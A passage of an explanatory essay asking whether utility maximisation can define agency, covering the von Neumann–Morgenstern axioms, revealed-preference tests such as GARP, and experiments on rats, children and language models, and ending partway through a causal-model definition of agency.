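# Can economic rationality define agency? Beavers, trees, infants and machines as test cases

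## What the economic definition of an agent says, and the cases that test it

An agent is a system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence (AI) research define an agent more precisely as a system whose behaviour maximises a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, or whose choices are at least consistent enough for an observer to describe them that way. This definition suits people who buy, sell and take risks, but researchers now apply it much more widely. Beavers, trees, human infants and machines are hard cases for it.

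Beavers dam streams largely by instinct, but they also choose which trees to fell. A tree has no brain, yet it grows roots where there is water and branches where there is light. Infants reach, protest and experiment long before anyone could establish a stable ranking of what they want. Machines range from thermostats to programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most people would probably call the infant and the beaver agents, but not the tree, and would hesitate over the machine. Can one definition sort all four, and if it gives the expected answers, does it do so for a good reason?

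### Preference, utility and policy

A woman can cycle to work or catch the bus. She likes a dry ride best, the bus second and a wet ride least, and this ordering is her preference. A utility function assigns numbers to it, say 10 for the dry ride, 6 for the bus and 0 for the wet ride. Such numbers exist only if her preferences are complete, meaning that she can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers the dry ride to the bus and the bus to the wet ride, she also prefers the dry ride to the wet one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences over a countable set of outcomes. She would like a taxi even more than a dry ride, but she cannot afford one. Her budget is a constraint, and maximising means reaching the highest number that the constraints allow.

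In the morning she does not know whether it will rain, so she compares the expected utility of cycling and taking the bus. To calculate it, she multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the chance of rain is p, cycling is worth 10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, and the bus is worth 6 in any weather. Cycling is worth 7 at a 30 per cent chance of rain, which is better than the bus, but only 5 at 50 per cent, which is worse. The two are equal at 40 per cent, so her policy, the rule by which her inputs determine her actions, is "cycle if the chance of rain is below 40 per cent, otherwise take the bus".

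*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the general form. A system observes a state of the world w, which occurs with probability ρ(w), and its policy P(a|w) fixes the probability of each action a in that state. The system is rational if its policy maximises

$$\langle U \rangle = \sum_{w} \rho(w) \sum_{a} P(a \mid w)\, U(a, w)$$

For the commuter, w is the forecast. When the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain, her utility for cycling is 7. This number is already an average over dry and wet rides, which the definition allows.

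The gaps between the numbers matter only when there is risk. If outcomes were certain, 3, 2 and 1 would describe her preferences as well as 10, 6 and 0. When it might rain, they would not, because a woman with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would keep cycling up to a 50 per cent chance of rain. Determining the size of the gaps requires preferences over gambles as well as outcomes, and those preferences must meet further conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Economists can often observe preferences only through purchases, and they use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether a record of purchases is consistent.

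### Rationality about means and about ends

Economic rationality is a matter of fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are, so the calculation does not test whether 10, 6 and 0 are good values to assign. A woman who gave the wet ride 10 and the dry ride 0 would set out in storms and be no less rational. Rationality does not require success either. The commuter who cycles on a 30 per cent forecast of rain and gets soaked has still chosen well. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly interprets "rational" in computer science as bounded rationality, which means making the best decision on limited information.

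Philosophers often require more of an agent than the economic definition does. Harry Frankfurt, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry recounts, held that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. The commuter, for example, may wish that she minded the rain less. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons that bear on their actions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites both accounts in support of its own utility-based conception of agency, so the two traditions are not strictly rivals. They do differ over changes in goals. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that agents in nature, including humans, revise their final goals as well as their plans. An economist can record such a revision as a new utility function,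 but the theory of maximisation gives no grounds for calling the new function better than the old one.

Moral agency, the capacity to deserve praise or blame, is a separate matter, since a system could choose consistently without being morally responsible for anything. The principal–agent relation in law and economics is also separate. In that relation, an agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes this sense from the one used in computer science.

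### Economics, the AI textbook and agent foundations

It is a little misleading to speak of *the* economic definition of an agent, because economists refer to agents constantly but economics never sharply defines agency, as Davis (2001) observed in *Agent identity in economics*. The question of what qualifies as an agent rarely comes up, since whoever writes an economic model names the households and firms at the start and gives each an objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these textbook cases with the real world, where the distinctions are less clear. Decision theory does define a *rational* agent, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes that as the standard definition among economists and computer scientists. The paper then loosens the definition to include real systems, which maximise only approximately.

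The most influential AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), separates agency from rationality. It defines an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides that follows the book, writes the agent function as f : P* → A, a mapping from the history of what the system has perceived to an action. The stock example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. To judge whether an agent is rational, someone must also set a performance measure and check how well the agent does on it. A vacuum cleaner that moved back and forth without ever sucking would still be an agent, though a bad one. Roli's list of agents includes thermostats, and Russell and Norvig accept such cases because they treat "agent"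 as a tool for analysing systems, which can be applied even to a clock if that helps, and not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, restores some rationality to the definition of an agent. *Three types of constraints in the space of agents* uses "agent" for entities that behave as if they want the world to be a certain way and that act with some coherence or competence to make it so. This definition does not require sensors, and a whole lineage of organisms under natural selection can qualify.

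People in this field still disagree about whether utility maximisation belongs in a theory of agency. Under the essay *Agency is not a natural kind*, one commenter objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern rationality, and that agency can be explained well without them. The essay's author largely agreed, but saw a hidden assumption in AI safety that agents will inevitably seek to become rational. If that were true, Russell and Norvig's two steps would tend to merge over time. But the assumption is a claim about how agents develop, and it needs separate evidence.

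### Three claims in one sentence

"An agent maximises utility" can express three different claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a system behaves *as if* it maximises. Anyone can check this by watching what the system does. If the commuter had got her 40 per cent rule from a neighbour and never weighed anything herself, her record of rides would look the same. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, call this sort of success external rationality. Their example is the anthill, an efficient structure that results from the simple behaviour of ants, none of which is aiming to build it. An as-if explanation predicts behaviour by treating a system as pursuing a goal, and requires no assumptions about what goes on inside it. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by ascribing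 beliefs and goals to it, can also be used without such assumptions.

A stronger claim is that the system contains a process that maximises. A robot taxi contains such a process if it scores the available routes for time, cost and comfort, then takes the one with the best total. To establish this, an engineer would have to open the taxi up or know its design, because watching it drive would not be enough. Barnard and Simon's internal rationality is close to this claim, but it requires only that the system represent a goal and represent its behaviour as directed at that goal. The system need not succeed. A taxi with an outdated map might take a poor route every day and still score routes. Barnard and Simon thought that we can see inside a system only when we have designed it ourselves. That exception is narrower now than it was in 2003, because engineers train neural networks without writing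 their rules, and they don't learn from the training what the finished network computes.

The strongest claim is that maximising is what *makes* the system an agent. Observing its choices and examining its inner workings are not enough to establish this. Someone could grant that the commuter's choices fit a utility function, and even that she does the calculations, and still hold that she is an agent because she starts her own movements or acts for reasons. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) base a mathematical theory on rational, goal-driven behaviour but say they do not take this to exhaust the philosophical concept of agency. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a forum summary of a 2023 paper by Samir Okasha, similarly separates the thesis that organisms are agents from the heuristic of treating them as if they were. A model of tree growth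 that predicts well supports the heuristic, but inferring the thesis from it requires the strongest claim as an extra premise, which the model does not supply.

### Action as the effect of beliefs and desires

Philosophy has its own standard view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and starts from intentional action. If you switch on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, switching on the light. On this view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason. In its simplest form, a reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, such as wanting to see and believing that the switch will help. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement. Many later philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, add intentions as a separate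 ingredient, because plans guide action in ways that passing desires cannot.

Expected utility theory clearly resembles the standard theory, with probabilities in place of beliefs and utilities in place of desires. The difference is that the standard theory requires mental states to cause the movement, and one of Davidson's examples shows the difficulty this creates. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His desire caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not *do* it. The standard theory therefore requires mental states to cause the movement "in the right way", and nobody has found an account of the right way that satisfies everyone. The as-if version of the economic definition avoids this difficulty, but an observer who had only the outcome to go on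 would record the fall as a choice like any other.

The standard theory looks too demanding for beavers and infants, and even more so for trees. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, so only humans who can speak would be agents of this kind. Most philosophers who accept the causal theory are less strict, but they usually require inner states that represent how things are and how they should be. It is often hard to show that an animal has such states, because what looks like a desire may be a simpler drive. The theory's defenders can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds, such as the self-maintenance of a bacterium. That is reasonable, but the theory then doesn't explain what all agents have in common.

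### Admitting too much or too little

Barnard and Simon judge a definition of agency by two conditions taken from the logician Alfred Tarski. It must be formally correct, meaning that it introduces no contradiction, and materially adequate, meaning that it captures something close to the concept people already had. The economic definition meets the first condition, and the four cases test whether it meets the second.

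A definition of agency is too broad if it includes things that nobody has reason to call agents. If an agent is whatever plays a part in explaining a change, then glaciers and forest fires are agents. As Barnard and Simon remark, a glacier can uproot a young tree and so can a football player, yet we still want to say that they are not agents in the same way. Mathematical criteria do not automatically help. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) warns that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation, the condition that characterises the best policy over time. A definition is too narrow if it excludes clear cases of agents, as a requirement for stable preferences might exclude infants. Definitions of software agents vary by author. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) excludes basic chatbots and any system that keeps no memory between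 inputs, which would presumably exclude Roli's thermostat too.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. Each capacity is a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores barely above zero. A sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, scores low but has some claim to being an agent, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand in the current has no such claim, even if it follows a path similar to the larva's. A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't settle the question, because someone has to choose the seven capacities and decide what counts as having them. A tree's score, for example,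 will depend heavily on whether growth counts as behaviour.

The boundary problem is the task of saying which systems are agents, which are not, and why. It is easy to confuse with finding a system boundary, the line between one system and its surroundings. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a machine that shows the difference, a common two-part design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The "actor" picks actions that the "critic" scores highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to predict the true reward more accurately. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the two together behave as a reward maximiser. An observer who draws the system boundary around both will therefore describe the same machine differently from one who draws it around each part, but this doesn't settle whether the actor, the critic or the pair is an agent.

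The two tasks affect each other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses four conditions for agency: a system must be an individual with its own boundary, be the source of its actions, have goals or norms, and steer its experience by them. An observer has to settle the first condition before testing for the rest. The paper concludes that a system has agency only relative to a frame, meaning the choices an observer has already made, such as which variables to use and where the system ends.

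## Consistent choice as the test of an agent

An observer can check from a system's choices alone whether it behaves as if it maximises utility, because theorists have worked out which patterns of choice fit a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did this for gambles, and the economist Sydney Afriat did it for purchases in 1967. Economists have since used such results to test rats, children and language models, and some of the models have scored higher than people.

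### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Elliott Thornley sets out the four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The first two, *completeness* and *transitivity*, applied to the commuter's ranking of rides and buses, and here they must also hold for every gamble.

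*Independence* requires that if she strictly prefers X to Y, then for any third lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, she strictly prefers the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z to the mixture pY + (1 − p)Z. Suppose she prefers a dry ride to the bus, and a coin toss decides whether she travels at all. She should still prefer "dry ride on heads, stay at home on tails" to "bus on heads, stay at home on tails", because the two gambles differ only on heads. *Continuity* rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Some risk of rain must be small enough for her to cycle, and some risk short of certainty must be large enough for her to take the bus. If she liked dry rides best but refused to cycle at any risk of rain, even one in a billion, she would violate this axiom.

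Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery exactly as the agent does. The axioms also explain the commuter's numbers. If the dry ride gets 10 and the wet ride 0, the bus's number depends on the chance of a dry ride at which she is indifferent between cycling and the bus. For her that chance is 60 per cent, so the bus gets 6. The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, her preferences determine every other number.

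This does not mean that she multiplies anything in her head. We also cannot observe that she satisfies the axioms, because they cover every conceivable gamble. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options. To test a real shopper, an economist needs a condition that applies to the few things the shopper has actually bought.

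### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose the shopper has 10 to spend on apples and pears each day. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear 2, and she spends all 10 on 2 apples and 4 pears, or (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends all 10 on (4, 2). But on Monday (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so she could have bought it and spent the other 2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's purchase shows that she strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). On Tuesday she turned down (2, 4), which would also have cost 8, so that purchase shows the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

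GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Write x_t for the basket she buys at prices p_t. She directly reveals that she likes x_t at least as much as x_s if she could have afforded x_s at the time:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

She indirectly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if a chain of such comparisons leads from x_t to x_s. GARP requires that whenever such a chain exists, x_t did not cost strictly less than x_s on the day she bought x_s. Chains matter because, with three or more goods, several baskets can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other.

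Afriat's theorem is the counterpart for purchases of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A record satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, rising in every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all } s, t$$

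Here u_t is the utility of the basket bought on day t, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of money on that day. For the shopper, Monday's prices give u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −2λ_Mon, and Tuesday's give u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ −2λ_Tue. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no values of u and λ satisfy both inequalities.

If she had bought (6, 2) on Monday and (2, 6) on Tuesday, she would have been consistent, because each basket would have cost 14 on the other day, more than she could afford. One utility function that fits these choices is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is apples and b is pears. Both baskets score 10, and nothing she could afford on either day scores more. The function a^0.37 + b^0.37 also fits, to a close approximation. As Andrews notes, many different utility functions can be consistent with the same finite record of choices.

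Few people pass the test perfectly, so economists also measure how badly someone fails. One measure is Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, economists shrink the shopper's budgets, counting an alternative as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the largest e at which her choices are consistent. The baskets she rejected each cost 8 of the 10 she spent, so the contradiction remains at any e above 0.8, and her index is 0.8. Economists usually interpret this as her having wasted a fifth of her money.

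A shopper can violate GARP and still score 1 on the index if a basket she rejected would have cost exactly her whole budget. Money-pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could make from her, avoid this fault. A trader with access to both days' prices could buy each basket for 8 and sell it to her for 10, making 4 on the 20 she spends. However, a tiny change in her purchases can make these indices jump.

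### Whether capable systems must be consistent

A money pump can also be an argument that inconsistency is a mistake. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap he likes. He starts with an apple, and a trader gives him a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then the apple for the banana and a penny. He has his apple back but has lost three pennies.

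Writers on AI safety have used cases like this to argue that a sufficiently advanced AI's choices will maximise expected utility. Their first premise, which they often credit to "coherence theorems", is that any agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Their second premise is that a sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.

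Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to a utility function and does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

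That leaves money pumps, which are weakest as an argument for completeness. Thornley imagines someone who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make her prefer that pot. If the extra dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She does not rank the two at all, although she can still pick one if she has to. Her preferences then violate completeness, so no utility function represents them.

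The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested how a trader might exploit her. The trader offers her a choice between taking the egg with a dollar and going on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. She does not prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so she may go on. She does not prefer the album to the egg alone either, so she may then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off than if she had accepted the first offer. But her preferences do not compel her to do this. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under that policy, once she has turned down the egg and dollar, she takes the album.

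Thornley argues that this policy never forces her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can work out what she will do later. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could force her to act against her preferences only if she liked B less than A, which would rule B out, and liked C less than B. By transitivity, she would then also like C less than A. Since she can look ahead, she would have seen that both later options were worse than A and taken A.

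A commenter below the essay thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness, and that there might be other ways to establish Dutch book arguments. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but his pumps for the other three assume completeness. He also presents the axioms as requirements of rationality, not predictions about advanced machines. A trader can still profit from the man with the fruit, at least if the man never looks ahead. Even so, Thornley's reply raises a problem for the economic definition of an agent. Under a strict reading, a capable system with preferential gaps would not be an agent, even though the gaps had caused it no losses.

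### How well random choice does

Consistency is also weak evidence of preferences, because random choices are often consistent. Suppose the shopper picks a point uniformly at random on each day's budget line. The two lines cross where she buys 3⅓ of each fruit. Her Monday basket would have left her with change on Tuesday only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ apples, and since she could buy anything from 0 to 10 apples on Monday, the chance of that is one third. Similarly, her Tuesday basket would have left her with change on Monday only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ pears, which also has a chance of one third. A contradiction requires both, so its probability is 1/9, and she passes the test 8 times in 9 without having any preferences.

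The experiments on animals are open to a similar objection. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) summarises the work of John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues, in which rats and pigeons pushed levers for food. The number of pushes allowed was the animal's income, and the amount of food per push set the prices. Each budget lasted about two weeks, until consumption had settled. The experimenters then raised the price of one food and adjusted the income so that the animal could still get exactly what it had been eating. A consistent consumer should not eat more of the food whose price has risen, and 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons ate less of it. *GARP for Kids* describes this test as much less rigorous than the tests on humans.

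A rat that pushed the levers at random would also pass this test. Suppose it has 100 pushes a day at one pellet each, and gets about 50 pellets from each lever. The experimenter halves the food per push on the left lever and raises the allowance to 150 pushes, which is enough to obtain the old diet. The random rat now pushes each lever about 75 times and gets about 37.5 pellets from the left, down from 50. A fall in consumption therefore cannot rule out random pushing, though it does not show that real rats push at random.

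Gary Becker had made the general point in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He imagined consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. At the shopper's prices, a large group of them would buy on average 5 apples and 2.5 pears each on Monday, and 2.5 apples and 5 pears each on Tuesday. They buy fewer apples when apples are more expensive, as the law of demand predicts, although none of them pays attention to prices. Their average baskets even satisfy GARP, since Tuesday's would have cost 12.5 on Monday, more than the budget of 10. An economist who saw only the averages could conclude that a single careful consumer was maximising apples multiplied by pears.

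In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found something similar when they replaced the human traders in an auction with programs that made random bids and offers. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. When the rules stopped buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking less than their costs, the random traders achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders achieve. Without those limits they did worse. This budget constraint and the rules of the auction produced most of the efficiency that an economist might have credited to the traders' intelligence.

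Becker's consumers and Gode and Sunder's programs look rational only in aggregate. An individual who chooses at random will frequently make inconsistent choices when given enough budgets whose lines cross. A serious test therefore has to track each individual's choices across many such budgets and compare them with simulated random choices.

### Children and students

Harbaugh and colleagues ran this test with 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21). Each participant got an 11-page packet. Each page listed three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice from one budget line, so the children did not need to do any arithmetic. Participants had 30 seconds per page to circle the combination they liked best, then went through the packet again and could change their choices. The experimenters then picked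 one page, let the participant change that choice one last time, and handed over the chosen snacks.

The table compares the results with two simulations. In one, a computer chose uniformly from each page. In the other, it chose each combination as often as the participants had.

| Group | Average violations of GARP (11 choices) | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
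| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random, uniform | 8.91 | 0.648 | – |
| Random, weighted | 8.29 | 0.749 | 2% |

Even the youngest children did far better than chance, and the sixth graders did about as well as the undergraduates. Harbaugh and his co-authors found no significant link between the sixth graders' consistency and their scores on a mathematics test. They warn against concluding that only 26 per cent of second graders can choose rationally, since more of them might fail a harder test.

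Harbaugh and his co-authors first recruited economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory, as their adult comparison group. In interviews afterwards, these participants said they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations and had cared less about the snacks. Most had picked the combinations at the ends of the budget lines, knowing that this would guarantee a pass. The researchers replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied revealed preference.

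### Language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a similar test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 tasks with different prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. The model's average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, and the human averages were between 0.963 and 0.985. The model is unlikely to have scored this well by chance, because 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

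The researchers then stated the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. The model's index fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for sharing and 0.894 for food. When they offered 11 options instead of a free choice along the budget line, the index fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

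In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four models newer than GPT-3.5. They also tried putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt and replacing free answers with multiple choice. Each cell below gives the average index for risk, then for sharing.

| Model | One task at a time | All tasks in one prompt | Multiple choice |
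|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, average human scores range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. The two larger models scored above these averages, and their scores barely changed with the format, so GPT-3.5's sensitivity to format was not a permanent feature of language models. But these tasks involve only two goods, and Andrews suggests that richer tasks might be more demanding.

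Other studies have tested consistency without using budgets. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer preference cycles, with a rate below 1 per cent in the largest, and a utility function fitted their choices better. The researchers took this as a sign that value systems emerge with scale. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that generated reasoning before answering complied more often, while those that did not often failed basic requirements.

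In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most attractive. A model then chose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. As an outcome improves, the model should never choose it *less* often. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41.3 per cent of comparisons, GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 Nano in 25.3 per cent. Reasoning raised the figures to 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent. The largest model, GPT-5.4, was less consistent than GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning.

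This standard is strict, since a model that chose one version 50 per cent of the time and a better one 48 per cent of the time would fail. Thornley's preferential gaps may also account for some of the failures. A model that has to choose between two options it does not rank may choose arbitrarily, so the rate at which it chooses an option need not rise steadily as the option improves. But a model that never chose any of the seven versions would pass, because its score would never drop. The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, but they do show that a model whose preferences rarely cycle among a fixed set of outcomes can still be quite inconsistent in closely related choices.

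Several other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000, yet all but one of its open-weight models tended to favour whichever option came first. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral choices. The choices within a set fitted a single ranking of principles in 36 of the 60 sets, but no model achieved this in all 12. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two stated prices should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap, but often did not. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about any preferences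 the models may have.

### What a higher score shows about agency

GPT-3.5's consistency index averaged 0.998 for choices involving risk, and the second graders' averaged 0.93 for choices of chips and juice. These scores are not comparable because the tests were different. Even on identical tests, the gap would be hard to interpret. In Harbaugh's experiment, the sixth graders had a higher index than the undergraduates, but it would be implausible to conclude that 11-year-olds are agents to a greater degree.

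A very simple program that spends half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, could beat them all. Its purchases would always maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, so it would satisfy GARP on any number of budgets and score exactly 1. It would also buy less of a good when its price rose, and so pass the further check that Chen and colleagues used to make sure that GPT-3.5's choices were not simply clustered in one place. If consistency were what makes a system an agent, this program would be a better example than any child. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics who thinks insects are better models of economic agents than people are, might accept something like this, but most people would probably take it as a reason to doubt the definition.

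The children also had a stake in their choices because they were going to eat the snacks. Wang and colleagues could offer their models only hypothetical payments, and removing these did not substantially change consistency. They suggest that language models may have no utility function of their own. The economists in Harbaugh's pilot scored well because they knew the theory, and the text used to train language models presumably contains a lot of it. A high score could therefore reflect a stable want, a rule of thumb or familiarity with this kind of problem, and the index can't be used to tell these apart.

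If a model has a stable want, it should keep that want when the wording of a problem changes. *AllocBench* (2026) tested four models on when to spend a limited budget on a type of case that might or might not come up again. In an abstract version, each model waited for evidence of a repeat more than 70 per cent of the time. When the same problem involved software tools, none waited more than 12 per cent of the time. Tak and colleagues found that a prompt suggesting mild fear could stop a model from gambling altogether, while only slightly lowering its compliance with the axioms. Its choices stayed fairly consistent but fitted a different utility function.

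Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason why its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role. This is sensible experimental design, but the resulting score describes the model only in that role. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats these tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. The tests can support the as-if claim for the formats and roles tested, which is useful for predicting the model's choices in them.

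Low scores are also hard to interpret. A second grader who contradicts herself four times in 11 pages may have been bored, may have changed her mind about juice, or may never have had a preference between three bags of chips and two boxes of juice. None of these explanations suggests that she is not an agent. An infant is too young to take the test and so has no score.

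## Why every behaviour fits some utility function, and the proposed repairs

The shopper who contradicted herself over apples and pears failed GARP only because the economist had assumed that more fruit is always better. Without that assumption, a utility function that gives every basket the number 5 fits her purchases, since whatever she buys gets the highest number available. Afriat's theorem rules this function out by requiring utility to rise with every good. A general definition of an agent can't do the same, because nobody knows in advance which quantities should raise the utility of a tree or a robot. Unless the definition restricts the utility function in some other way, every system counts as maximising one.

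### Two functions that fit anything

The first utility function that fits every behaviour is a constant one. If every outcome has a utility of 5, every gamble over outcomes has an expected utility of 5, so a stone that lies still maximises expected utility as well as anything could. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces this point to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. They noticed that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with whatever a system does.

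Banning constant functions would not solve the problem, because a utility function over whole histories can also fit anything. A history h is the full record of what a system has perceived and done. For any system with a deterministic policy π, let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would choose at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

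This function assigns 1 to following π and 0 to any departure from it, so it is not constant, and the system's actual behaviour is strictly better than the alternatives. The same construction works even for the man who paid three pennies to get his own apple back. He maximises his utility if his function assigns 1 to histories in which he trades in a circle and pays at every step, and 0 to all others. The money pump shows that he made a mistake only if we assume that he cares about the fruit and money he ends up with, and not about how he got there.

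Neither function helps predict behaviour. The constant function is consistent with every behaviour, and nobody can write down the function over histories without already knowing what the system will do.

### A definition that covers every variable

Jørgensen and colleagues run into this problem in their mathematical theory of agency. They work with causal models in which every variable, such as whether a heater is on, has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on other variables. If the variable is a decision, its mechanism is a policy. The context c consists of all the other mechanisms, such as how strongly the heater warms the room and how the weather varies. A rationality relation R specifies which policies count as rational in each context. In the version they mainly use, called best response, these are the policies that maximise expected utility:

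$$R(c) = \arg\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,c}\,[\,U(V)\,]$$

Here s ranges over the available policies and V stands for all the variables in the model. If F(c) is the system's policy in context c, the system is an agent relative to R and U when F(c) belongs to R(c) for every c.

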